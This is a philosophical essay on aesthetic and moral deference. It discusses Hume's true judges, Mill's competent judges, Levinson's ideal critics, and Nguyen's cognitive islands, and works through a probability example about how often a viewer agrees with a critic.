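According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rebecca Wallbank and Jon Robson suggest that deference about art can have a value of its own. Taking a friend's word can strengthen the friendship, and refusing it may insult her. A community may feel closer because its members accept that Mozart's works are magnificent. People may also express who they are partly through whom they trust. These benefits are real, but they come mostly from trust in general, and a friend who praises a piece of music would probably be happier if her listener went to hear it.

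### The child and the calculator

Madeleine Ransom and Errol Lord argue that deference can stunt a person's taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their concern with a child who uses a calculator instead of working out a sum herself. She gets the right answer but doesn't learn to do the next sum. Similarly, a student who accepts her teacher's verdict on every poem gets no practice in noticing what makes poems good, and won't be able to judge a poem the teacher hasn't read. This is close to Hills's claim that people acquire moral understanding by practice, but here the student fails to gain a skill that would have led her to further truths about poetry.

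Both philosophers concede that total novices can benefit from deference. A child who can't yet add has nothing to practise, and someone who has never listened closely to jazz may hear only a blur. Lord considers his position fairly optimistic, although he thinks deference is never quite ideal.

The calculator comparison also suggests that an expert's verdict can help a learner who has already tried to judge for herself. A child who does a sum and then checks it on a calculator learns more than one who never finds out whether she was right. Similarly, if a trainee wine taster ranks six bottles and then hears her teacher's ranking, she can go back to the bottles they ranked differently. So how the verdict affects her development depends a good deal on when she hears it and what she does next.

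The argument also applies only if the person has some reason to develop the skill. Few people have time to become good judges of wine, architecture, poetry and jazz. Someone who has chosen to focus on poetry loses little by trusting a friend about which wine to bring to dinner.

### Acting on reasons one can't yet see

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wallbank and Andrew Reisner argue that accepting another person's verdict can also lead to further inquiry. Someone who has no confidence in her own taste may never open a difficult novel until she believes, on another person's word, that it is good. They add that deference may benefit her in the long run even if some of the beliefs she accepts are false, because the reading it leads to may help her discover other truths.

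Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) examines what it is like to be such a learner. A student takes a music appreciation class to learn to value classical music. She doesn't enjoy it yet and can't say what is good about it, so her reason for listening is hard to state. She would have a clear reason if she only wanted an easy grade, but then she wouldn't be trying to learn to love the music. If she already loved it as she hopes to, she wouldn't need to try.

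Callard says the student acts on a proleptic reason, one based on a value she grasps only in part but hopes to grasp more fully. She may motivate herself with things she already cares about, such as a good grade or the teacher's approval, but she recognises that these aren't the real point and hopes to need them less as she learns. Callard's account also bears on Paul's problem about having a child. If people often come to value a new way of life gradually, they don't have to choose it all at once in ignorance.

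The music student defers to other people in one respect, since she relies on them for much of her confidence that there is something to hear, but unlike Brandon she intends to outgrow her guide. Her trust may still be misplaced. With enough effort people can come to like mediocre things, and they will then tend to think the effort worthwhile, as Paul's vampires do. If the student could now hear things in the music that she used to miss, and explain why they matter, that would be better evidence that the teacher was right. But she gets that evidence late, and on what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, where only experts can tell who the experts are, she may have had no good way to choose her teacher.

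Someone still has to choose the music before the student can appreciate it, which is one reason testimony matters in aesthetic education, as Nguyen stresses in *The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony*. He proposes that people are willing to accept on someone's word that a work merits being found beautiful, but not that it is beautiful. Tim, for instance, could accept Jane's word that the jazz album deserves an admiration he can't yet give it. But on the fitting-attitude account the two claims are equivalent, so the distinction better describes what Tim may say than what he may believe.

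### Critics who point things out

A teacher or critic can do more for a learner than give verdicts. In *Critical Communication* (1949), the philosopher Arnold Isenberg discussed a critic's remark that the outline of the foreground figures in El Greco's painting *The Burial of the Count of Orgaz* rises and falls like a wave. An argument from this remark to the conclusion that the painting is good would also need a rule that wavelike outlines make paintings better. Nobody believes in such a rule, since plenty of dull pictures have wavelike outlines.

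Isenberg thought the remark instead works by directing the reader's eyes. The words "like a wave" fit many lines, so a reader learns which quality the critic means only when she looks at the painting and finds it there. If the criticism succeeds, she sees what the critic sees. She may then agree that the painting is good, or she may see the wave and remain unimpressed.

Isenberg's account helps with a puzzle that Gorodeisky and Marcus raise about criticism. Many philosophers hold that aesthetic knowledge comes directly from experiencing a work, but a reader seems to learn from a critic by reflecting on a text. According to Isenberg, the text changes what the reader sees in a painting, and she judges the painting by what she then sees.

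If a critic only calls the painting a masterpiece, readers have to trust her about its merit. If she describes the wave, they have to trust that something is worth looking for, which they can check within a minute or two. They can still talk themselves into admiring what a famous critic admires, but they have at least looked at the painting and may disagree with her.

Brandon's audio guide does for him roughly what Isenberg thought critics do, so a person can have excellent criticism and still depend on it too much. Riggle likens what audio guides, critics, art teachers and friends offer to invitations, and sees a danger when someone treats the invitations as requirements and never makes any of his own. A good teacher can guard against this by sometimes showing a student an unfamiliar painting and saying nothing about it.

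### Judgments where only the result matters

Nguyen limits his argument to activities that people value mainly for the sake of taking part. He expects a similar demand for independence in games, exercise and education, but not in the sciences, history or the courts, where people mostly need correct answers. The argument doesn't cover even some judgments about art. An art historian tracing how a style spread wants to get the history right, and sometimes ought to defer to other people's judgments of the paintings.

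The museum director who buys a Turner for the public is in a similar position, and so is Miss Beevor in the case Fileva discusses. Her pupil Cordelia needs a true opinion of her prospects as a violinist, and it hardly matters whether Miss Beevor found it rewarding to form one. The arguments from authenticity and development are also weak in such cases. A head teacher hiring a piano instructor isn't trying to express her own taste, and if she will never make another such appointment, she has little need to train her ear.

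Nguyen says he would be sad to see *Ulysses* settled, but relieved if philosophers produced a book whose arguments settled the main questions of ethics. He would still want to read the arguments and be convinced by them. People may have good reasons to understand morality for themselves, but the main reason can't be that working it out is interesting. It would be grotesque for Enoch to ignore his careful colleague's advice because he enjoyed deciding for himself whether a war was just.

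Experts sometimes have a reason not to defer to one another even when only the result matters. Nguyen cites Finnur Dellsén's argument that scientists should reason independently within their own fields. Outsiders rely on agreement among experts, and the agreement is valuable only if the experts haven't copied one another. Similarly, if four members of a prize jury simply adopt the opinion of the most distinguished member, the jury's unanimous verdict is no better evidence than her opinion alone.

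## Experienced judges as a standard of value: Hume and Mill

A jury's agreement is worth little unless its members are better placed to judge than other people. David Hume and John Stuart Mill each described what puts someone in that position. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume argued that the standard for judging art is the shared verdict of critics with certain qualifications. About a century later, Mill argued that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who know both.

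### Hume's true judges

Hume starts from two common opinions that seem to conflict. One is that there is no disputing about taste, because a feeling of pleasure in a poem, unlike a belief about a mountain's height, doesn't represent anything outside itself and so can't be mistaken. The other is that some preferences are absurd. Hume says that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as wrong as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

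Hume accepts that beauty is a feeling in the mind and not a quality of the poem. But he thinks poems have qualities that naturally tend to produce this feeling, and that people are similar enough for these qualities to please nearly everyone whose faculties are working properly. A hurried or careless reader has no more reason to trust his response to a poem than a man with a fever has to trust his palate.

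Hume thinks most people's taste is defective in some way, and he lists five things a good critic needs. The first is delicacy, the ability to notice every ingredient of a work, however faint. She also needs practice with that kind of art and with the work itself, because a first reading is usually too hurried to show how the parts fit together. She must have compared many works, because someone who has seen nothing better may greatly admire even the crudest painting for its bright colours. She must be free of prejudice, which means forgetting whether the author is her friend and, if he wrote for a different audience, taking that audience's point of view. And she needs good sense to follow the work's reasoning and judge how well the work serves its purpose. Hume calls the few people who have all five qualities true judges. Their "joint verdict", he says, "is the true standard of taste and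 beauty".

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste the wine in a large barrel. Both say it is good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

Hume adds that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, though it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. In art, he thinks, general rules provide the kind of proof that the key provided for the kinsmen. To correct a bad critic, one states a rule about what pleases people and gets him to accept it through examples where he feels the effect himself. One then shows him that the rule also applies to the work he misjudged, where the same quality is fainter, and he has to conclude that he missed something.

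The key proves that there was leather in the wine, but not that leather makes wine worse. A villager who enjoyed a hint of leather could agree with the kinsmen about what was in the wine and still think it excellent. Hume would presumably answer that people dislike a strong taste of leather, so anyone with a fine palate will dislike a weak one. But a taste can be unpleasant when strong and pleasant when weak, like the taste of salt in soup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* also observes that Hume never gives a clear example of a rule of taste. So the story is good evidence that some people notice more than others, but not that people who notice the same things would like or dislike them equally.

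Shelley (1994) points out in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste* that each kinsman was also partly wrong, because each thought the wine had only one foreign flavour. In Cervantes's version they simply mention the flavours they taste, so Hume seems to have introduced the mistake. Anyone who listened to both kinsmen would have learned about both flavours, which is a reason to consult several good tasters.

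Hume doesn't expect true judges to agree about everything. A reader may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard by which any of these preferences is mistaken. People also respond more readily to characters who share their country's customs. Shelley thinks such blameless differences explain why Hume asks for a joint verdict. If two friends disagree about a poem and a true judge sides with one of them, the judge may just share that friend's temperament. But if one true judge after another sides with the same friend, the other can't easily attribute the disagreement to temperament.

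Hume admits that the question of where to find such critics is embarrassing. He answers that whether someone has delicate taste or is free of prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. Some commentators have accused him of circular reasoning, because good art is what true critics endorse and true critics are those who endorse good art. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others think the five marks avoid the circle but lead to a regress, since someone must then judge whether a critic has made the right comparisons.

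Works with long reputations offer a way out of the circle. Homer pleased people in ancient Athens and Rome, and readers in Paris and London still admired him two thousand years later, so a critic who sees nothing in Homer is probably missing something. But these readers' judgments are less independent than they seem. Hume says that people of good taste influence those around them, and that each convert to a great poet makes further converts. If London schoolboys admired Homer mainly because their teachers did, their admiration adds little evidence beyond their teachers' admiration. Hume replies that authority can make a bad poet fashionable only for a time, because foreigners and later generations will see his faults. This reply is more convincing when the foreigners had different teachers.

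### Whether judges detect merit or create it

When Hume calls the judges' verdict the standard, he could mean either of two things. On what one might call the evidence reading, a poem's merit doesn't depend on the judges, but they are good at detecting it. On the definition reading, a poem's merit consists in the fact that true judges enjoy it or would enjoy it.

In a version of the evidence reading that Shelley discusses, the philosopher Jeffrey Wieand argues that Hume's real standard is the rules of art, which are generalisations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. On his view, true judges can make mistakes, so their verdicts are only a practical guide to the rules. Shelley objects that if any judge can be wrong about a poem, all of them could be wrong about it together, so their joint verdict couldn't be the standard, yet Hume says it is. Shelley concludes that true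 judges are ideal figures who never err. Ross (2008) argues in *Humean Critics* that they must be real people, because practice and comparison come only from accumulated experience.

Shelley's claim that true judges never err doesn't commit him to the definition reading. A perfect thermometer is never wrong about a room's temperature, but it doesn't make the room warm. The definition reading would, however, explain why true judges can't all be wrong.

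One of Hume's examples shows the difference. He thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, level with the essayist Joseph Addison. Many later readers have considered Bunyan the greater writer. Suppose they are right, and that every critic in Hume's day agreed with Hume. On the evidence reading, those critics may have had all five marks and still overlooked Bunyan's merit. On the definition reading, that is impossible. Either the critics weren't true judges, perhaps because they were prejudiced against plain religious prose by a tinker, or they responded as true judges do and Bunyan was no better than they thought.

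On the definition reading, it is hard to explain why these five marks matter and not others. If delicacy is on the list because delicate readers tend to enjoy good poems, then the poems must already have been good. Hume's own reason is that everybody values good sense, delicacy and freedom from prejudice in a critic. But Ross proposes adding imaginative fluency and emotional responsiveness. On the evidence reading, her additions would help people pick better critics. On the definition reading, they could change which poems are good, including centuries-old ones. A defender could answer that the longer list only better describes the judges who mattered all along, but he would still have to explain why those judges mattered.

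Ideal judges aren't available, so on either reading, someone who relies on a real jury should treat its verdict as evidence of merit. Even if merit is by definition what ideal judges would enjoy, five real jurors may fall short of the ideal and choose the wrong book. The readings differ over how one could discover the mistake. If merit is independent of the judges, other evidence might reveal the mistake, such as what has pleased readers for centuries. If merit depends on what ideal judges would enjoy, one has to find something wrong with the jurors, such as haste or a grudge against the author, or show that better judges would disagree with them. The fitting-attitude account, on which a beautiful thing merits appreciation, doesn't by itself decide between these readings.

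### Levinson's question

Neither reading explains why someone who isn't a true judge should care what true judges enjoy. Jerrold Levinson called this the "real problem" with Hume's standard. Suppose a man happily spends his evenings with thrillers and television theme tunes. He accepts that ideal critics, Levinson's term for true judges, prefer Proust and Mozart. Even if he also accepts that Proust and Mozart are better, it isn't obvious why he should switch to them.

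Levinson's answer is roughly this:

1. Some works have gone on pleasing people across many generations and cultures, which makes it reasonable to think that they can give unusually rewarding experiences.
2. Ideal critics are people whose taste lets them appreciate these masterpieces fully.
3. So when ideal critics enjoy some other work, that is a sign that it can give rewarding experiences too.
4. The man has reason to want more rewarding experiences than he now has, so he has reason to try what ideal critics enjoy and to develop his taste if he needs to.

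The answer avoids Hume's circle by identifying masterpieces by their survival, not by the critics' approval. It also appeals to the man's own interests. He should care about the critics' pleasure because it is a sign of what he might be missing, not because the critics have authority over him. This fits the evidence reading better, and Riggle (2013) reports in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* that Levinson prefers to say that the critics' responses track aesthetic value.

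The weakest step is from what a work does for an ideal critic to what it would do for this man. *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal* (Kieran, 2008) argues that people are unlikely to know reliably how an ideal version of themselves would respond to a work, because their aesthetic character would change as they refined it and because appreciation also draws on a person's life history. Levinson could reply that the man doesn't need to know exactly how he would respond. If very different people have enjoyed Mozart for more than two centuries, the man probably doesn't need an unusual temperament to enjoy him. This reply is good for someone who has the time and has never listened seriously, but much weaker for someone who has tried for years and is still bored.

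Levinson himself raised a different worry, that people who became ideal critics would all have the same taste. He suggested that they would still differ because they had reached perfect taste by different routes, could have different favourites among equally good works, and would experience the same works differently. Riggle replies that on Levinson's own definition, a person's distinctive taste is a set of preferences, so different histories and experiences don't count. Different favourites might only mean that one critic is in the mood for Warhol today and the other for Motherwell.

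Riggle also doubts that sharing other people's taste is a loss. In *On the Aesthetic Ideal* (2015), Riggle imagines a listener deciding whether to learn to appreciate Schubert's piano sonatas or Brahms's. She discovers that someone with exactly her taste has chosen Schubert. That hardly seems a good reason for her to choose Brahms.

Riggle thinks the real danger is that people will lose works they love. His character Oliver loves Proust and Radiohead and doesn't care much for Mozart. An ideal critic promises him access to all the beauty in the world if he perfects his taste. Oliver is tempted but fears his attachment to Radiohead won't survive, much as close friendships may not survive a move abroad. Riggle also quotes the painter Charles Burchfield, who loved the countryside around his home so much that he had no wish for Italian skies.

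This objection counts against taking the ideal critic as a model for one's whole life with art. Riggle says Levinson proposed this and Hume never did. The objection doesn't show that Oliver should ignore what critics say about Mozart. He could give Mozart a few evenings and stop if he found himself caring less about Radiohead.

### Mill's competent judges

Levinson's answer assumes that a person who can enjoy both Mozart and theme tunes is well placed to say which is more rewarding. Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, relied on a similar idea about pleasures in general. He held that happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable for its own sake. Opponents said that a theory like this was fit only for pigs, since pigs enjoy pleasure too. Mill answered that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others, and he offered a test for telling which. With its application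 to human faculties, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity.
2. Only people who have experienced two pleasures are competent to compare them.
3. If all or almost all of these people decidedly prefer one of the two, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable pleasure.
4. Almost all people who know both prefer pleasures that use their higher faculties, such as intellect and imagination, to merely bodily ones.
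5. So pleasures that use the higher faculties are more desirable.

The second chapter of *Utilitarianism* also describes a stronger preference. People "competently acquainted with both" pleasures may choose one even though it brings more discontent, and refuse to give it up for any amount of the other. Mill thinks the pleasure they choose is then so superior in quality that quantity matters very little.

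Critics of the first premise say that it puts Mill in a dilemma. If poetry is better only because it is more pleasant, the difference is one of quantity. If it is better for some other reason, such as being nobler, then pleasure isn't the only thing that makes an experience good. A defender can reply that how good a pleasure is may depend on its kind, just as a painting's value isn't fixed by its size. The critic will then ask what makes one kind better than another, which Mill's test doesn't explain.

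The fourth premise looks false, because professors of literature often spend their evenings on things like quiz shows instead of reading. Mill thought that people often choose a nearer and lesser good out of weakness, as when they indulge themselves at the cost of their health. A defender can add that what someone chooses on a given evening isn't the preference that matters. A professor who watches quiz shows five nights a week might still refuse to give up reading for any number of quiz shows. This is a fair reply, but she might also refuse to give up jokes, good food and warm baths for any amount of poetry. If so, her refusals show that she wants both kinds of pleasure, not that she ranks one above the other.

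The third premise again raises the question of whether the judges' verdict is evidence of value or defines it. Two of Mill's remarks elsewhere in the book suit the evidence reading better. He says that questions about ultimate ends are "not amenable to direct proof", and that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it. His claims that the pleasure competent judges prefer "is the more desirable" and that there can be no appeal from their verdict sound like a definition, but a country's highest court can make mistakes even though nobody can appeal against its rulings.

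Suppose that all the competent judges prefer poetry to quiz shows out of snobbery, and get less from poetry than they think. On the evidence reading, poetry could still be the worse pleasure. On the definition reading, poetry is the better pleasure because they prefer it, unless Mill can disqualify snobs. He excludes preferences that come from a sense of moral duty, but snobbery is a different motive. It is also hard to see how a judge could explain her preference on the definition reading. If she mentions something good about poetry, then that is what makes it better, and her preference is only a sign of it.

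Mill's argument is stronger if the judges' preference is evidence of value. But the quality of evidence from a panel of judges depends on how its members came to be on it.

### Who ends up on the panel

Suppose that 100 people spend a year going to chamber concerts and watching quiz shows. At the end, 36 prefer the concerts and 64 prefer the quiz shows. The 36 keep going to concerts and still watch an occasional quiz show. Sixty of the other 64 stop going to concerts, and 4 continue because their spouses like the music. Five years later, a researcher wants judges who know both pleasures well, so she asks the people who still do both. Her panel has 40 members, and 36 of them, or 90 percent, prefer the concerts. That looks like Mill's "almost all", although only 36 percent of the people who tried both had preferred the concerts.

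The music may be as good as the panel believes, but the panel would have looked much the same if the music had been worse. If 100 people spent a year memorising railway timetables and only the 5 who enjoyed it carried on, those 5 would probably all recommend it. People tend to give up anything that takes effort if they don't enjoy it, so those who remain are partly selected for approving of it. This can happen with Hume's judges too, since few people practise reading epic poetry for years unless they like it.

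Mill thought that people easily lose the capacity for higher pleasures when they lack the time or opportunity to use it, and that they then take up lower pleasures because these are the only ones they can still get or enjoy. He doubted that anyone who remained equally capable of enjoying both had ever knowingly and calmly preferred the lower. On this view, the 60 people who stopped going to concerts aren't competent judges, so the researcher was right to leave them out.

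That is plausible for some of them. Suppose the researcher talks to all 60 and finds that 36 never learned to follow the music, while 24 followed it well but liked quiz shows more. If she adds those 24 to her panel of 40, the 36 panel members who prefer concerts make up about 56 percent of the new total of 64. So the strength of the verdict depends heavily on how she classifies the people who left. She has to classify them by something other than their preference, such as whether they can recognise a returning theme. If she assumes that anyone who prefers quiz shows must have lost the capacity for music, no result could count against the music. Testing the judges for consistency wouldn't remove the problem either, because the original panel of 40 could be perfectly consistent.

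A further difficulty is that training changes what people enjoy. Hume observed that ordinary ballads sound harsh only to people who are used to better poetry, and that very inferior work is painful to someone who knows the best of its kind. Suppose that a woman gets 6 units of enjoyment from an evening of ballads and 2 from an evening of string quartets. After a long course in music, she gets 1 from the ballads and 8 from the quartets. She now truthfully reports that quartets are much better for her, by 7 units. But the course has improved a good evening by only 2 units, from 6 to 8, and may itself have included many dull evenings. Mill wouldn't accept that units of enjoyment capture the quality of a pleasure. Even so, the trained woman is comparing both kinds of music as she enjoys them after the course, while an untrained listener deciding whether to take it needs to compare the ballads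 as she enjoys them now with the quartets as she would enjoy them later.

Mill's defenders can again point out that he meant people who remain capable of both pleasures. The trained woman can no longer enjoy ballads, so she isn't a competent judge of them. A musicologist who still loves ballads but would give them up before quartets is a much better judge. This is the right reply, but it means long training can disqualify a judge as well as qualify her. By Mill's own standard, people with refined taste who find popular music unbearable are poor judges of how good it is for those who like it.

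Competent judges may also disagree. Mill first asks for the preference of all or almost all of them, but later says that if they differ, the majority's verdict is final. On the definition reading, this has the odd result that one person's change of mind could turn the worse pleasure into the better one. On the evidence reading, a majority of 51 to 49 is simply weak evidence. A defender could treat the majority rule as a way to reach a decision when people need one, rather than as a claim about what is better.

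Hume's point about temperament shows why counting votes may mislead even when the majority is larger. Suppose that 100 people know the pleasures of solitary reading and good conversation equally well. Of these, 55 are reserved and prefer reading, while 45 are sociable and prefer conversation. By majority rule, reading is the better pleasure, but a sociable person would do better to ask the 45. Hume could simply call the difference blameless, whereas Mill's majority rule doesn't allow that verdict.

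### What the verdict means for other people

If a fair panel of people who can enjoy both pleasures strongly prefers one, that is good evidence of how the two rank for people like them. Someone who already loves ballads and quartets but has time for only one this year can reasonably follow the panel's preference. A teenager with a good ear who has never heard a quartet has reason to try some, because she may well become like the panel's members.

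The verdict has a weaker claim on people who can't enjoy one of the pleasures and aren't likely to learn. Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question. But Socrates may not know the fool's side very well either, because he knows how a fool's pleasures feel to him, and they may feel quite different to someone who wants nothing else. A defender of Mill might say that Socrates remembers his own youth, before he took up philosophy. Those memories are some evidence, but he wasn't a typical fool even then, since he went on to become a philosopher.

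Hume is more hopeful about ordinary readers. He says that many people who have only a faint sense of beauty when left to themselves can enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out. For them, a true judge's verdict is worth following because they can probably come to enjoy what the judge enjoys. If a reader is still bored by *Paradise Lost* after someone has shown her its best passages several times, the verdict gives her reason to believe that the poem is great, and perhaps to want her local library to keep it, but much less reason to spend another evening on it.

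The literary scholar Michael Clune appeals to Hume to defend expert judgment against the charge that hierarchies of taste have no rational basis. Chicago Review's *Ideas as Aesthetics* explains that, if the charge were right, telling someone to prefer *Madame Bovary* to the television show *The Apprentice* would be an act of social domination. Hume's account helps because a critic can have real qualifications and can point to things in the novel that a viewer of the show hasn't noticed. Such a critic may reasonably say that *Madame Bovary* offers more to someone who can enjoy both. But she would also need to know something about a tired viewer before telling him that he would be better off reading it tonight.

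## How a non-expert can tell who is an expert

Hume thought that people could settle which critics are true judges by arguing about facts, such as whether a critic has had practice or holds a grudge. But a reader who knows nothing about poetry may be unable to tell whether practice has improved a critic's judgment. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen argues that in some subjects a person must already have some expertise to recognise an expert. If so, people with bad judgment may choose bad advisers, who make their judgment worse.

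### Tests that a novice can read

Suppose two climatologists recommend opposite policies, and each cites studies that a listener can't evaluate. The one who argues more skillfully may not be the better scientist. Nguyen follows the philosopher Alvin Goldman in thinking that the listener's best hope is to look at each expert's track record.

Judging a track record sometimes takes expertise too, but not when the results are visible in ordinary life. If a car that wouldn't start does so after a mechanic works on it, the driver has evidence that the mechanic is competent, even if she knows nothing about engines. Anyone can test a supposed axe-thrower by asking him to hit a target. Passengers can't assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they know that planes rarely crash, which gives them reason to trust the profession as a whole and the licences it grants. Nguyen calls such fields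 obvious, and adds that obviousness comes in degrees. Checking an accountant's work, for instance, may take some algebra.

He calls a field subtle if novices can't tell its good results from its bad ones. A sound proof in number theory may look like mechanically generated nonsense to a novice. Particle physics is also subtle, but a novice can check it indirectly, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this indirect calibration.

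A cognitive island is a subtle field that no field with results anyone can check depends on. Nguyen thinks morality and art are likely examples. An immoral person won't recognise good moral advice, and someone who hears only noise in free jazz may suspect that the whole genre is a fraud. It is also hard to think of a field that relies on jazz critics' verdicts and has results anyone can check.

In other fields, outsiders can run tests, but only with great difficulty. Nguyen suggests calling such a field a cognitive swamp. Elijah Millgram points out that a university dean can't judge job candidates outside her own subject, so she relies on the department. Its members often just count the candidate's publications, which means relying on the specialists who reviewed them. Millgram also thinks the mortgage crash happened partly because high finance is hard to check from outside.

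Art seems less isolated than Nguyen's description suggests. If a wine taster says which grape a wine comes from, anyone can check the label, and if a critic says that a theme from the first movement returns in the last, a musician can find it in the score. But like the key in Hume's barrel, such checks show only that the expert notices things, not that what she notices makes the wine or the music better. Nguyen doesn't insist that any field is a perfect island, but thinks the extreme case helps explain the milder ones.

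### The credentials problem

Michael Cholbi argues that moral experts can't help the people who need them. His argument, as Nguyen presents it, is roughly this:

1. To recognise a moral expert, a person must be able to tell good moral advice and reasoning from bad.
2. Only someone who already has moral expertise can do that.
3. Someone who has moral expertise doesn't need advice from other experts.
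4. So nobody who needs a moral expert's advice can recognise a moral expert.

Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. Nguyen points out that the argument also depends on morality being isolated, since otherwise people could check moral experts indirectly. He adds that if the argument works for morality, it should work for every other cognitive island.

Nguyen rejects the third step. He has plenty of musical training, yet he regularly asks other musicians which albums to buy or who is the best voice teacher in town. Cholbi treats people as either complete novices or experts who need no help, but most people who seek moral advice are neither. They can judge some moral questions well and need help with others.

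In one of Nguyen's cases, a teacher has to decide immediately whether to report a student for plagiarism, and the student claims not to have understood the citation rules. The teacher's friend Samantha almost always reaches the same moral conclusions as he does, but in moments, while he may take a month. She thinks the student should have another chance, and he defers to her. He doesn't think she knows more than he does, so he needs no expertise beyond his own to recognise that she is reliable.

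In another case, a man who knows he is prone to racial insensitivity asks his friend Jed about an idea for a Halloween costume. Jed says it is insensitive. The man doesn't see the problem, but he wears a different costume. He trusts Jed about race because Jed is sensible about moral questions that the man can judge for himself.

This case is less secure than Samantha's. The man says he wouldn't trust just anybody about race, because he thinks plenty of people are oversensitive or humourless. But if he has a blind spot about race, he may also be wrong about who is oversensitive. He could have passed over several better advisers before he chose Jed. Nguyen is right that competence in one part of morality is some evidence of competence in another, but the evidence is weaker if the man has already excluded everyone who regularly tells him things he doesn't want to hear.

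People also use advisers to confirm what they already suspect. Someone hurt by a spouse's remark may wonder whether she is overreacting, and feel surer of herself when a sensitive friend is indignant too. Nguyen thinks even silence can be evidence. If a person has morally trustworthy friends who would tell her when she was being rude, the lack of recent complaints is a small reason to think she has behaved well. This evidence is weaker if her friends might not speak up, and many people would rather keep quiet than have an awkward conversation.

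Nguyen's reply does not solve Cholbi's credentials problem for complete novices. He admits that the problem may be more serious for music, or for economics if that is also an island, because many people know nothing about these subjects, whereas hardly anyone thinks of himself as a complete moral novice. The parent who hears nothing worthwhile in rap is such a novice. This parent can judge whether the professor of music theory is an honest friend, but has to rely on a university for assurance that she knows about music.

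### The agreement problem

Partial experts face a different difficulty, which Nguyen calls the agreement problem. If Evelyn has seen many films, she can judge the editor by comparing his verdicts with her own. But then it seems she could never have reason to think him a better judge than she is. Whenever they disagree, she will think he has made a mistake, so she could conclude at most that he is as good as she is.

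His answer is that people can also consider how they came to agree. He gives three cases:

- *Challenger.* An academic adviser, Scott, keeps producing new arguments against a student's considered opinions. On reflection the student usually finds Scott's arguments better and changes his mind.
- *Explainer.* Judith shares a friend's moral intuitions, but she can explain them far better than he can, and her explanations ring true to him.
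- *Sensitive.* Xiu points out details in a work of art that her companion had missed. Once he sees them, he agrees that they matter, and they change his view of the work.

In each case, one person has reason to think the other is more expert. The student now finds his original opinions naive, and Scott saw what was wrong with them. If the two had started out with the same opinions, the student would have had no reason to think Scott the better judge.

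Xiu's case provides the best evidence, because her companion can check part of what she says by looking for the detail in the painting. Scott and Judith may just be persuasive. A student who spends years with a clever but misguided teacher will also come to find his earlier opinions naive, much as Paul's vampires look back on their human preferences. Even with Xiu, her companion relies on his own taste to decide that the details matter.

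### What agreement is worth

The agreement problem also looks less serious with some arithmetic. Suppose that every film is either good or not, that Evelyn judges correctly with probability *a* and the editor with probability *e*, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when they are both right or both wrong, so the probability that they agree is

*ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*).

If Evelyn is right 70 percent of the time and the editor 80 percent, then out of 100 films they will on average both be right about 56 and both be wrong about 6, so they will agree about 62. If Evelyn knows only that she is right 70 percent of the time and that they agree about 62 percent of films, she can work out that the editor's accuracy, *e*, is (0.62 − 0.30) ÷ 0.40, or 0.8, which makes him the better judge. Of the 38 films they disagree about, he is right about 24 and she is right about 14, so she shouldn't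 assume that he is mistaken whenever they differ.

But this depends on *a*. Suppose Evelyn thinks she is right 70 percent of the time but is actually right only 30 percent of the time. Then the same 62 percent agreement means that the editor is right only 20 percent of the time. They both misjudge 56 films and both judge 6 correctly, and she mistakes their shared errors for insight. An adviser who does so much worse than a coin toss must have a systematic flaw, such as a prejudice, but people do have prejudices about art and morals.

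| How often Evelyn is right | Agreement with an adviser who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 62% |

If Evelyn's verdicts are no better than guesses, every adviser will agree with her half the time, however good or bad he is, so she can't use agreement to judge him. This is the credentials problem. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she will agree with the good adviser about 53 percent of films and with the bad one about 47 percent. That difference would be hard to detect over 100 films, because chance alone often shifts such a rate by about 5 points.

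Very high agreement, however, suggests that two people share mistakes. If Evelyn is right about 70 percent of films, an editor who is never wrong will agree with her about only 70 percent. If they agree about 95 percent, their mistakes can't be independent. He must share most of hers, and because they differ about only 5 films in 100, he can't be more than 5 percentage points more accurate than she is. People who look for the critic who agrees with them most are therefore likely to find someone who makes most of the same mistakes.

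This may be a good way to find films they will enjoy. But it supports a worry of Rebecca Wallbank's, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When a listener and a critic both find a piece beautiful, that shows they have similar taste. To infer that the critic is accurate, the listener needs a reason to think her own taste is accurate, and it isn't clear where she would get one. Wallbank's main claim is that people don't know how reliable critics are and lack the means to find out.

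Meskin's view that snobbery and poor education make people unreliable judges of art is hard to reconcile with Wallbank's, because if we can't measure how often critics are right, we can't measure how often they are wrong either. But Meskin can have evidence of snobbery without knowing which paintings are good. If a critic praises a wine when she sees an expensive label and dismisses the same wine when the label is hidden, an observer with no palate can tell that something other than the wine's taste affected her verdict.

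Wallbank's doubt applies to first-hand judgment too. If Evelyn has no way to check her own taste, she has little reason to rely on it over the editor's.

### The public licence problem

Finding an expert for oneself is easier than finding one whom everybody accepts. Sarah McGrath points out that morality has no equivalent of an eye test that would let people establish whose moral judgment is good without first agreeing on moral questions. Nguyen calls a generally accepted way of evaluating experts a public licence. He argues that a cognitive island cannot have one if people disagree substantially within it.

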